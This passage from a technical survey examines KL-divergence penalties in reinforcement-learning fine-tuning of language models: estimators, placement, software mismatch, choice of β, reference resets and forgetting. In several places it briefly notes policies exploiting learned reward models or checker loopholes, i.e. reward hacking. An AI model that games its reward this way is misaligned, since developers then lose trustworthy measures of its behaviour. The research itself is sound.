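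Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared the options on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should approach 100% on such problems. In one of their two training libraries, GRPO without a correction for the software mismatch peaked at 73% and then collapsed, and with capped token-level weights it peaked at 82% before collapsing. Discarding responses with large response-level weights kept training stable up to 95%, but progress was slow. The losses had no KL penalty, so this is evidence about weighting the reward, though weighting a penalty would involve the same choice.

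### Different software for generating and training

Fast generation and training need different programs, commonly vLLM for generation and PyTorch's FSDP for training. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Yao, Liu and colleagues reported the problem in August 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model. For certain tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. They also found that vLLM did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, so the trainer couldn't compute exact weights without a patch.

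The average gap between the two programs is small. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a divergence of around 0.001 during a stable run. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured the divergence at fixed weights on three models and found 0.00038 to 0.00074 nats per token with default settings, and 0.00033 to 0.00077 across different rounding settings.

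These figures are estimates of KL(s‖π), the second term in the identity at the start of this section, so they give the size of the error in measured drift. If the training software supplies the log probabilities of both policy and reference, k1 understates the generated text's divergence from the reference by 0.38 to 0.74 nats per thousand tokens. In this case k1 is exactly zero before the first update, since the two models are identical. If the code instead uses the generator's recorded log probabilities for the policy and the training software's for the reference, k1 averages 0.38 to 0.74 nats per thousand tokens before any training. With β = 0.04, this deducts 0.015 to 0.03 from the reward per thousand tokens, which slightly favours shorter responses. At a drift of 0.01 nats per token, the error is 4% to 7% of the drift, but early in training it could exceed the drift.

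The gap matters more for importance weights. Between nearby distributions, the variance of a token's weight is about twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0005 nats per token gives a variance of about 0.001. If the tokens were independent, the average squared weight of an 8,000-token response would be about 3,000. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch in whole-response log probabilities grew with length in bfloat16. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16, another 16-bit format, which has a smaller range but three more bits of precision.

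The average gap can also be small even when a few tokens have very large gaps. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network, are especially prone to extreme gaps because a tiny rounding difference can change the selection. In one such model, Yu and colleagues found that exact token-level weights made their bound on gradient error more than twenty times as large as it was with no correction. They cap the weights instead, with a tighter cap where the model is more confident. DeepSeek records the selections made during generation and reuses them in training.

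The usual KL graph may not show the damage caused by a mismatch between the generation and training software. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM with a generator built to match the training software bit for bit. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward with vLLM fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while the reward in the matched run stayed around 0.93. During that fall, k1 and k3 against the old policy stayed nearly flat, because the training software had computed both sets of probabilities and the estimates therefore left out the distribution vLLM sampled from. The estimates rose when vLLM's recorded probabilities were used for the old policy, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4.

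The average divergence between the programs is a poor guide to whether training will collapse. Ke and colleagues trained four models, and all four collapsed in the default runs. Keeping 32-bit precision in the part of the training computation that encodes token positions prevented collapse in all four, even though it reduced the divergence by only 3% to 22%.

Matching the two programs exactly is a more complete solution. In the Thinking Machines experiment, this brought their divergence to zero, and training was stable without importance weights. Generation was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a thousand short responses in a separate test. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a newer attempt to use the same computation for generation and training. Even with exact matching, a trainer that takes several steps per batch still needs importance weights after the first step, because the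 model has changed since the batch was sampled.

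## Choosing the coefficient and the reference

Even if the penalty has the right gradient and is computed on the right samples, someone still has to choose the coefficient β and the reference model. β determines how heavily each nat of drift from the reference is penalized, but it sets no limit on the total drift.

Let R(D) be the highest average reward a policy can earn at a drift of D nats. The policy gains from drifting further as long as an extra nat brings in more reward than it costs, so the objective R(D) − βD peaks where

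R′(D) = β.

Where that happens depends on the reward. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy drifts 0.69 nats on a question the reference answers correctly half the time, and 4.6 nats on one it answers correctly 1% of the time. In the earlier one-in-a-million example it drifts only 0.19 nats, because drifting further would increase the penalty more than the expected reward.

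A developer can instead choose a target drift D and let the coefficient vary. The final drift is then roughly known in advance, and runs with different seeds or reward models become easier to compare.

### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β with a controller that compares the measured divergence with a target:

eₜ = clip( (KLₜ − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ).

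The clip cuts the relative error off at ±0.2, and the gain of 0.1 scales it down further, so β changes by at most 2% per update and needs 35 updates to double. One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats. With that target and a starting β of 0.1, three updates might go as follows:

| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0.1020 |
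| 8.8 nats | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.1030 |
| 6 nats | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.1010 |

When the measured KL is below the target, the controller lowers β and so encourages more drift. At the start of training the policy equals the reference and the measured KL is zero, so β falls by 2% at every update. If the policy takes 100 updates to get near the target, β will have dropped to 13% of its initial value, and the policy can overshoot the target while β rises again. Something like this may have happened in the 2023 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, in which a PPO run with an adaptive controller began to lose reward midway. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward.

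The controller holds the estimated divergence at the target, so errors in the estimate shift the true divergence. If the estimate is too high, the policy stays closer to the reference than intended. For example, with k2 and two normal distributions of equal width, an estimate of 8 nats corresponds to a true divergence of 3.1 nats. If truncated sampling or stale batches make the estimate too low, the true divergence settles above the target.

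An estimate that is right on average can also lead the controller to adjust β wrongly, because the clip makes a reading of 10 and a reading of 1,000 raise β by the same amount. The earlier policy that had cut a response from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 has a true divergence of 0.105 nats. Suppose the target is 0.1. On batches of a thousand samples, k3 is about 0.005 nine times out of ten and 1 or more the rest of the time. Each low reading lowers β by 2% and each high one raises it by only 2%, so β keeps shrinking even though the drift is above the target.

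A persistently negative reading lowers β by 2% at each update, to a tenth of its value after 114 updates. β stays positive because each update multiplies it by a positive number, but it approaches zero, and so does the penalty's weight. If drift makes the reading more negative, as it can with a forced minimum length, a lower β allows more drift, which pushes the reading further below zero.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which trains models on preference data with help from a lie detector, describes a controller that protects against some of this. It is a PID controller, so it also responds to accumulated past error and to the error's rate of change. It filters out batch-to-batch noise in the KL estimate. It can strengthen the penalty by raising β, but it never lets β fall below its starting value of 0.05. In a typical run on a 70-billion-parameter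 Llama model, the measured KL stayed close to its target of 0.15. The filter and the floor would not correct an estimate with a constant bias.

Most developers had returned to a fixed β by 2024, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). That study set β to 0.05, or to 0.0325 with its larger reward models. A lower β helped only with reward models of 70 billion parameters, which fits the idea that a better reward model is harder to exploit, so the penalty can be weaker.

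### Published values of β

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a β of 0.02. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at 0 and 2. Values for reasoning models have fallen since early 2024, from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Yu, Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), and He, Liu and colleagues removed it in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) after testing 0.001.

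Some research runs from 2026 keep the KL penalty, and others turn it off. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) sets the KL coefficient β to 0.001. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that reason with tools, includes the k3 penalty in its loss but sets β to 0 in its table of settings, so the formula alone would lead a reader to think the penalty was active.

| Recipe | β | Placement and estimate | Reference |
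|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.02 | Reward, k1 | Fixed |
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | 0.04 | Loss, k3 | Fixed, or reset each round in an iterative version |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001 | Loss, k3 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO (2025) | 0 | – | – |
| Skywork-OR1 (2025) | 0 | Loss, k3, in tests only | Starting model, in tests only |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Varies by domain | Loss, k3 with importance weight | – |
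| Smaller Models (2026) | 0.001 | Loss, a "low-variance" estimator | – |
| DeepTool (2026) | 0 | Loss, k3 | – |

These β values are not directly comparable. At 10 nats per response, InstructGPT's β lowers the first token's credit by 0.2. DeepSeekMath's β is twice as large, but its effect on a single token is only about 0.006 by the earlier calculation, and the effect of DeepSeek-R1's β is 0.00014. The rewards also have different scales.

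Such a small coefficient can still matter. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in stages, raising the limit on response length each time. They used β = 0.001 in the first stage, then ran the second stage twice from the resulting model, once with the same β and once without the penalty. With the penalty, the divergence from the starting model quickly fell towards zero, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition hardly improved any further.

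One possible reason is that the advantages in a group average to zero, so their pushes largely cancel when the model has little left to learn from a question, while the penalty pushes steadily in one direction. k3's very large coefficients on tokens that the policy has nearly dropped may also have contributed. The comparison doesn't show that every penalty would have had this effect, because He and colleagues tested only k3 as a loss and measured the divergence from the original model throughout. Resetting the reference between stages would have removed the pull back to the original model.

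### Moving the reference

DeepSeekMath's iterative version resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. It also trains the reward model further on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% older data. Accuracy improved over two rounds, mostly in the first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps with a new reference every 400. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, also updates its reference at regular intervals, so that the reference can follow progress "without allowing a single large drift".

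Many small drifts can still add up to a large one. A reset sets the penalty to zero without bringing the policy back. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is

πᵢ(y) ∝ πᵢ₋₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for that reference with a coefficient of β/i, a result that *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses to compare resets with a falling β. In the two-response example, where the reference writes B 10% of the time, B earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, the rounds go as follows:

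| Round | Share of B | Divergence from the current reference | Drift from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 10 | 99.96% | under 0.001 nats | 2.3 nats |

A graph of the penalty would show a policy that stays within 0.12 nats of its reference and hardly strays from it by the tenth round. For normal distributions of equal width, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means. Twenty-six equal moves, one for each 400-step period in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, would therefore produce 676 times the divergence of a single move if they all went in the same direction, and 26 times if their directions were unrelated.

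Resets have a benefit beyond effectively lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets, although the schedule and resets have the same ideal policy in each round. The paper attributes this gap to resets keeping the policy near the region where the previous round found the reward model to be reliable. This explanation supports staying near a good recent model but gives no assurance of staying near the original one.

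Zhang and Ba move the reference continuously. Its weights are a running average of the policy's:

θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ.

They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, so the average mostly reflects the last thousand steps or so. Their equations for the gap between the policy and the average also show what happens to long-run drift. Treat the weights as a single number, with learning rate α, a constant reward gradient g and a constant F for how strongly the weights affect the output. If the average updates at every step, the gap settles at

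αg / (1 − η + αβF),

while the weights go on moving by (1 − η) times that gap per step. With a fixed reference, η is 1, so the movement stops. With η = 0.99 and αβF = 0.01, the gap is half as large as with a fixed reference, but after 10,000 steps the policy is about fifty times as far from its starting point. In practice the reward gradient shrinks as the policy runs out of reward to gain, which slows the movement.

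Zhang and Ba's moving-average method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 52.8%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 50.3%.

*ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far as the reference, in runs that continue into the phase where overoptimisation appears. With a reverse-KL penalty using k2 or k3, training still wasn't both stable and improving. The paper's explanation is that the penalty can stay small when the policy collapses onto a few "shortcut" responses, provided the reference also produces them. Raising β to 1 penalised every departure from the reference, including useful ones.

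*SPOGW* (2025), a method for designing workflows of language-model calls, uses the previous round's policy as its reference and applies the penalty only to responses with above-average rewards. It exempts the rest to avoid keeping the policy close to the reference on poor responses. But an average over responses selected by reward no longer estimates the KL divergence, so the penalty can't be relied on to limit it.

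*What Broke & Why* advises against refreshing the reference when its purpose is to preserve the original model's abilities. It argues that refreshing every hundred steps or so is safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. Otherwise, it recommends keeping the original reference, raising β or stopping training earlier.

### Why many reasoning recipes set β to zero

The usual argument for dropping the penalty comes from DAPO. As *SPOGW* summarises it, a model that learns long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway, which makes the restriction unnecessary. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which trains with DAPO, describes the divergence as acceptable in reasoning training. But the fact that a model moves far doesn't show that this is harmless. The argument depends on the reward. If a checker reliably recognises correct answers,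 the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, and the penalty mainly slows learning. But checkers can have loopholes too, and they score only the tasks in training.

Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the training program no longer has to store the reference's weights or run the reference on every response.

DeepSeek-R1's developers kept a small β but also relied on other protections. They used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. They did use learned rewards to train the final model for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Limiting training time restricts how far a policy can exploit a reward model, whatever the value of β.

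### The case for keeping a penalty

*APO* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, compared GRPO with and without the penalty. Without it, the model scored higher at most training steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. But it did consistently worse on general benchmarks, and its reasoning gradually declined later in training. *APO* attributes both to forgetting.

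*What Broke & Why* describes a similar failure, typically between steps 100 and 300, in which the reward climbs steadily and the run looks successful, but the divergence grows without bound and scores on held-out tasks fall. It recommends a β of at least 0.001. Zhang and Ba found that some penalty was needed to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights rather than a small set of added ones.

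Even a large β may not preserve all of the reference model's abilities. In early versions of InstructGPT, fine-tuning lowered scores on reading-comprehension benchmarks such as SQuADv2 and DROP. OpenAI tried to fix this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β as far as 2, a hundred times the default, with the original pretrained model as the reference. The scores didn't recover fully, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training restored the scores. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it has little direct influence on tasks that those prompts don't resemble.

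### Practice in 2026

The penalty remains common in training from human feedback, but developers of agents that use tools are dropping it. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different amounts of regularisation.

Developers of agents worry more about the gap between the policy and the model that generated its samples. An agent may take more than twenty turns to finish a task, often while the trainer is updating the weights. In TMax, Lambert and colleagues saw no instability below five turns and growing instability beyond ten. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi therefore discard the gradient of any token whose probability differs too much between the generating and training models. A newer method, DPPO, chooses which tokens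 to mask using a direct estimate of the divergence between the two models. Like PPO's clipping, these masks limit the distance to a recent policy but don't pull the policy towards the model from which training started.

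## Measured drift under each form of the penalty

The gradients derived earlier predict that k1 in the reward, k2 as a loss and k3 as a loss will keep a policy near its reference, while k1 as a loss and k3 in the reward will not. Several groups have trained language models with the same reward and different penalties, so their results can test these predictions. Most of them report accuracy, but only some measured how far the models moved from the reference.

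### Reward earned per nat

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions, and rewarded answers that matched the known ones. They plotted the training reward against the reverse KL per response. This plot distinguishes a better penalty, which gives more reward at the same drift, from a stronger one, which stops a run earlier on its curve. A comparison at a single β mixes up these two effects.

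k1 as a loss earned the least reward per nat, whatever the value of β. With the penalties that do pull the policy back, a larger β let the model reach the same reward with less drift.

k3 as a loss and the correct gradient traced similar curves, which Tang and Munos put down to the small distance from the reference. There is a duller possibility, because the comparison they plot uses a β of 0.001. By the earlier calculation, a penalty of that size adds only about 0.0001 to a typical token's gradient coefficient, so perhaps neither form did much. They report similar curves at other values of β too, which counts against this reading. They expected the two forms to separate in long runs, as they did in distillation, but left that untested.

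k1 as a loss can be worse than useless. In simulations with a hundred possible responses and no reward, Tang and Munos started the policy some distance from the reference and applied each penalty with four samples per update. The correct gradient reduced the divergence and k3 as a loss reduced it more slowly, while k1 as a loss let it grow. They attribute the growth to noise, which moves the parameters at random.

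### Three losses on two mathematics models

Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 as losses on Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on about 7,300 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers in the required format and a β of 0.5, 500 times the value in DeepSeek-R1. Each run lasted about 200 steps of 32 problems, which is less than one pass through the set.

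On the smaller model, the run with k1 was almost indistinguishable from the run without a penalty. In both, the average gap between the policy's and the reference's log probabilities rose to about 0.01. The k2 and k3 penalties held the policy near its reference, and the gap stayed below about 0.001. If these are averages per token, the policy drifted by roughly 7 to 12 nats per response in the first two runs and by about 1 nat in the runs with k2 and k3.

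A second curve from the same runs, labelled as the KL loss, can't be used to rank them because its values probably come from different formulas or scalings. It peaks near 0.00006 for the unpenalised and k1 runs and near 0.001 for the k2 and k3 runs. Taken at face value, these peaks would mean that the k2 and k3 models moved farther from the reference, the opposite of what the first curve shows.

The 7-billion-parameter model behaved the same way at first. Later the k1 run suddenly moved away from the reference, reaching a log-probability gap of about 0.08. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that k1 adds to the gradient. They show one curve for each setting, so the jump could also be due to chance.

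The penalties that worked were expensive. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on mathematics benchmarks and on three general reasoning benchmarks:

| Penalty as a loss | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
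| k3 | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The general scores can't show whether a penalty prevents forgetting, because the starting model displayed so little knowledge on these tests. Before training, the larger model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give its answer in a form the grader accepts. Without a penalty, the model learned the format almost perfectly during training, while with k2 or k3 it still got the format wrong in about a quarter of its training responses. A β of 0.5 kept it from fully learning even this harmless change, so the experiment does show that a strong penalty prevents learning.

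k2 kept both models closer to the reference than k3 did, and its rewards varied less. k3 scored slightly higher on average. That pattern doesn't show that either formula is better. If k2 simply pulls harder at the same β, it would produce less drift and less learning in just this way. A larger β for k3, or a smaller one for k2, might have made the runs coincide.

The size of the difference is a little surprising. At an average KL of 0.001 nats per token, a typical log ratio is around 0.045, and at that value the gradient coefficients of k2 and k3 differ by only about 2%. Most of the extra force must come from the few tokens whose probabilities changed a lot.

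### The reward against the loss

*A Comedy of Estimators* also tested penalties in the reward, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH for 250 steps with β between 0.05 and 1 and five responses per problem. Samples came from the current policy unless stated otherwise.

| Penalty | Result with fresh samples |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the highest accuracy |
| k3 as a loss | Stable, with lower accuracy |
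| k1 as a loss | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The collapse with k3 in the reward is the clearest result in this literature. It happened on both models at all four values of β, as expected from the sign of the gradient.

The instability of k1 as a loss seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that it was harmless on the smaller model. Writing the penalty as a change to the advantages partly resolves the conflict. k1 as a loss subtracts β from the advantage of every sampled response. Suppose two of the five responses to a problem are correct. Measured against the average of the other four, each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.5. With β = 1 these become −0.25 and −1.5, so training lowers the probability of all five responses, including the correct ones. This error cancels over many fresh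 samples, but it can be large in a single batch.

How much this matters depends on the size of the advantages. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, but *A Comedy of Estimators* did not divide them in these runs. For a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantages. A β of 0.5 under GRPO therefore adds about as much noise, relative to the advantages, as a β of 0.25 or less without the division.

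The text of *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that training on Qwen was unstable at 0.3 and 1 but much like the unpenalised run at 0.05 and 0.1, which fits this explanation. However, a figure caption in the same paper gives the unstable values as 0.1 and 1. On Llama, every value except 0.1 was unstable. Instability at 0.05 and 0.3 but not at 0.1 suggests that luck partly determined which runs failed.

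Reusing each batch for four updates caused the Qwen runs that used k1 as a loss to collapse at every β, which is consistent with the harmful gradient this loss has on stale samples. Runs with k1 in the reward stayed stable in a similar test.

The comparison that matters most in practice is between k1 in the reward, as in PPO, and k3 as a loss, as in GRPO. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher with k1 in the reward, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Both models improved in both areas, but Qwen gained more on the sciences and Llama more on mathematics, and the three science tests together contain only about 350 questions. These results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient transfers better to new subjects.

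A difference in strength between the penalties is unlikely to explain the advantage of k1 here. At the same β, k1 in the reward should restrain the model much more strongly, because it also counts the later tokens. Accuracy fell as β rose under both penalties, so the stronger restraint should have lowered k1's accuracy. Because of this trend, the experiment shows which penalty lowers accuracy less but gives no reason to expect that a penalty raises accuracy when samples are fresh.

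It is unknown whether k1 in the reward also kept Qwen nearer to its reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* measured the forward KL but not the reverse KL, on the MATH test problems and a biology test, and also measured how varied the policy's output was. With k3 as a loss, the forward KL stayed lower and the output stayed more varied. Both results agree with the earlier derivation, in which k3 as a loss follows the forward KL at each token. However, the objective penalizes the reverse KL, and a policy can have the larger forward KL and the smaller reverse KL, so these results don't show which model drifted less by the objective's measure. The paper concludes that neither the forward KL nor the variety of the output directly explains the difference in accuracy.

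### Repaired gradients and stale samples

Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.1 for 150 steps. Using k3 only as a loss did worse than using k1 in both places, k3 in both places, or k1 in the reward alone. Of those three, k1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics and k3 in both places did best on the sciences.

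This comparison is better evidence than the first because only the placement of the k3 estimate changes. But adding k3 to the reward both corrects the direction of the divergence and includes each token's effect on later ones. An additional run with k2 as a token-level loss would have separated these two changes, because that loss has the right direction but omits the effect on later tokens.

In its asynchronous runs, *A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model that generated the text could lag ten updates behind the one in training. The runs lasted up to 350 steps with β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 as a loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 as a loss, and k1 in the reward again scored higher in the Qwen2.5 model's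 final tests.

None of the four penalties has an exactly correct gradient on such old samples. Two of them helped anyway, perhaps because any pull towards a fixed model makes the policy change more slowly, which keeps it closer to the copy that generated its data. If so, the benefit comes from limiting the distance to a recent policy, and the masks that agent developers now use might provide it without a reference model.

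### Negative readings and spikes

The logged KL estimate can itself become inaccurate during a failing run. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, to solve small Sudoku puzzles, and compared k1, k2 and k3 as losses on whole responses. Learning was stable only with k2. With k1, the reward rose at first, then fluctuated violently and fell to zero. The KL estimate dropped far below zero, and the gradients grew out of control. With k3, the reward stayed low, and the estimate and its gradient had rare, extreme spikes.

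The paper attributes the k1 failure to the absence of any constraint. That explanation holds only for the first of the eight updates the recipe makes on each batch. On the later updates, when the samples are stale, using k1 as a loss pushes its average down, and nothing stops that average from going below zero. The negative reading therefore probably resulted from minimizing the penalty as coded. The approximate log probabilities of diffusion models may have made the problem worse.

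The choice between k2 and k3 mattered much less at the level of single tokens. In the same paper, replacing k3 with k2 in an older token-level method barely changed Sudoku accuracy, which went from 26.7% to 26.3% at the shortest response length and from 15.9% to 18.8% at the longest. This fits the formula for k3, which contains the exponential of a log ratio. That exponential can become extremely large when the log ratio is summed over a whole response.

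Single tokens can produce spikes too. In *Towards Transparent RAG*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for about 95 steps, with β = 0.04, to answer questions from supplied documents and cite the ones it used. With k3 as a loss, they saw spikes of up to 4.3 million and lower accuracy than with k2, which stayed smooth.

The smooth k2 curve is weaker evidence of small drift than it looks. A token with a k3 value of 4.3 million has a log ratio of about 15, which gives a k2 value of only 117. Its gradient coefficient is −15 under k2 and about −4.3 million under k3. So k2 would have shown only a small bump even if the policy had lowered the same token's probability just as far. The experiment does show that one token can dominate the k3 update. Many recipes clip the gradient, which shrinks such a step but leaves its direction unchanged.

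A stable penalty doesn't necessarily keep the policy stationary either. In the successful Sudoku training with k2, the reward and the divergence both jumped at around step 2,500. The paper's interpretation is that the model discovered the rules of the puzzle and moved decisively away from its reference.

### What these comparisons measured

| Study | Penalties compared | Distance measured |
|---|---|---|
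| Tang and Munos | k1 and k3 as losses, correct gradient | Reverse KL per response |
| Liu and colleagues | None; k1, k2 and k3 as losses | Gap in log probabilities, KL estimate |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, fresh samples | None; k1 and k3, each in the reward and as a loss | Forward KL, for the two stable penalties on Qwen |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, asynchronous | The same | None |
| *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* | k1, k2 and k3 as losses | Each penalty's own estimate |
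| Ren and colleagues | k2 and k3 as losses | Each penalty's own estimate |

Only Tang and Munos compared penalties at equal drift. The other comparisons use the same β for each penalty, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. A result at one β can therefore show that a penalty doesn't work, as with k3 in the reward, but it is poor evidence for ranking the penalties that do. Logged divergences also can't be compared directly when they were computed with different formulas.

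The results for the broken forms are largely consistent. No study found that k1 as a loss restrained a model, and k3 in the reward failed in every setting tested in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The evidence that k3 as a loss is worse in practice is weaker. Its accuracy was lower than that of k1 in the reward, and it was also lower on the document-based questions. But it matched the correct gradient in reward per nat, and it scored slightly above k2 in the runs by Liu and colleagues.

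The tests also cover a narrow range. Apart from the diffusion model, they use Qwen and Llama models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on mathematics, and the stated run lengths are 350 steps or less. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. The theoretical difference between k2 and k3 grows with distance from the reference, so it should be hardest to see in short runs.

### How far a model moves without a penalty

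The choice of penalty would matter less if reinforcement learning left models close to their starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that it tends to. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and no KL penalty on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate fixed example answers. They varied the settings over dozens of runs and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

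The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models' scores fell considerably, most of all after training on mathematics. The same difference between training methods appeared when a 7-billion-parameter robot model learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues then found that the best predictor of forgetting they tried was the forward KL between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic fit to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes did not predict forgetting consistently.

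In a small image experiment, the researchers could train to completion and choose the target answers themselves. They taught a network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many sets of labels were equally right. In this setting, the forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers chose the labels that kept the network closest to its starting point, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from where training ends up, not from the algorithm itself.

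Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes with some probability, while supervised examples can include text it would be very unlikely to write. Reinforcement learning also stayed close to the starting model when it didn't learn from wrong answers, so those negative examples don't seem to explain the small drift.

The tendency is relative, though. By the earlier calculation, a model that starts out right one time in ten could become always right with a drift of only 2.3 nats. The smaller model of Liu and colleagues began at about that accuracy, but without a penalty it drifted by an estimated 7 to 12 nats and was still far from always right. Learning the answer format accounts for some of this drift, but the run does not appear to have reached the closest solution.

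*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link between divergence and forgetting. GRPO again produced smaller divergences than supervised training did, and models trained with it lost less performance on other tasks. Across all models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Between two of the supervised methods, a larger divergence didn't always go with more forgetting. The divergences were estimated from only 100 examples, and noise in those estimates would weaken any correlation. The paper attributes GRPO's better retention to training on the model's own samples.

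Both studies measured the forward KL, which is more sensitive to lost behaviour than the reverse KL that the usual penalty targets.

### Does the KL term itself prevent forgetting?

A correlation between divergence and forgetting doesn't show that penalizing divergence would reduce forgetting. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) tested this more directly by training models with GRPO on one task after another, with and without the KL term. The final average accuracy was the same, but training without the term became markedly unstable in the later tasks. In the asynchronous runs, the penalty also helped by keeping training stable.

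*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse-KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 gave no reliable improvement. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a strong one could reduce learning on the new task without restoring old skills. The result transfers only partly to reinforcement learning, because the penalty compared the trained model with its reference on partial responses from a fixed dataset that the trained model might never have written.

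Two experiments described earlier suggest the opposite. *APO* reports worse general scores without the penalty. In the other experiment, a forward-KL penalty preserved much of the mathematical ability that Qwen3 models otherwise lost in chat training, though a reverse-KL penalty was far less reliable.

The tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Training on mathematics creates little pressure to lose the skills that mathematics uses, while a reward for pleasant conversation may push a model to lose them. The length of training may also matter, since *APO* reports that reasoning declined only later in training. Shenfeld and colleagues turned to their image experiment partly because they couldn't easily train large language models to convergence, so their language-model results describe early training, before an unpenalised policy has had time to drift as far as the reward would take it.

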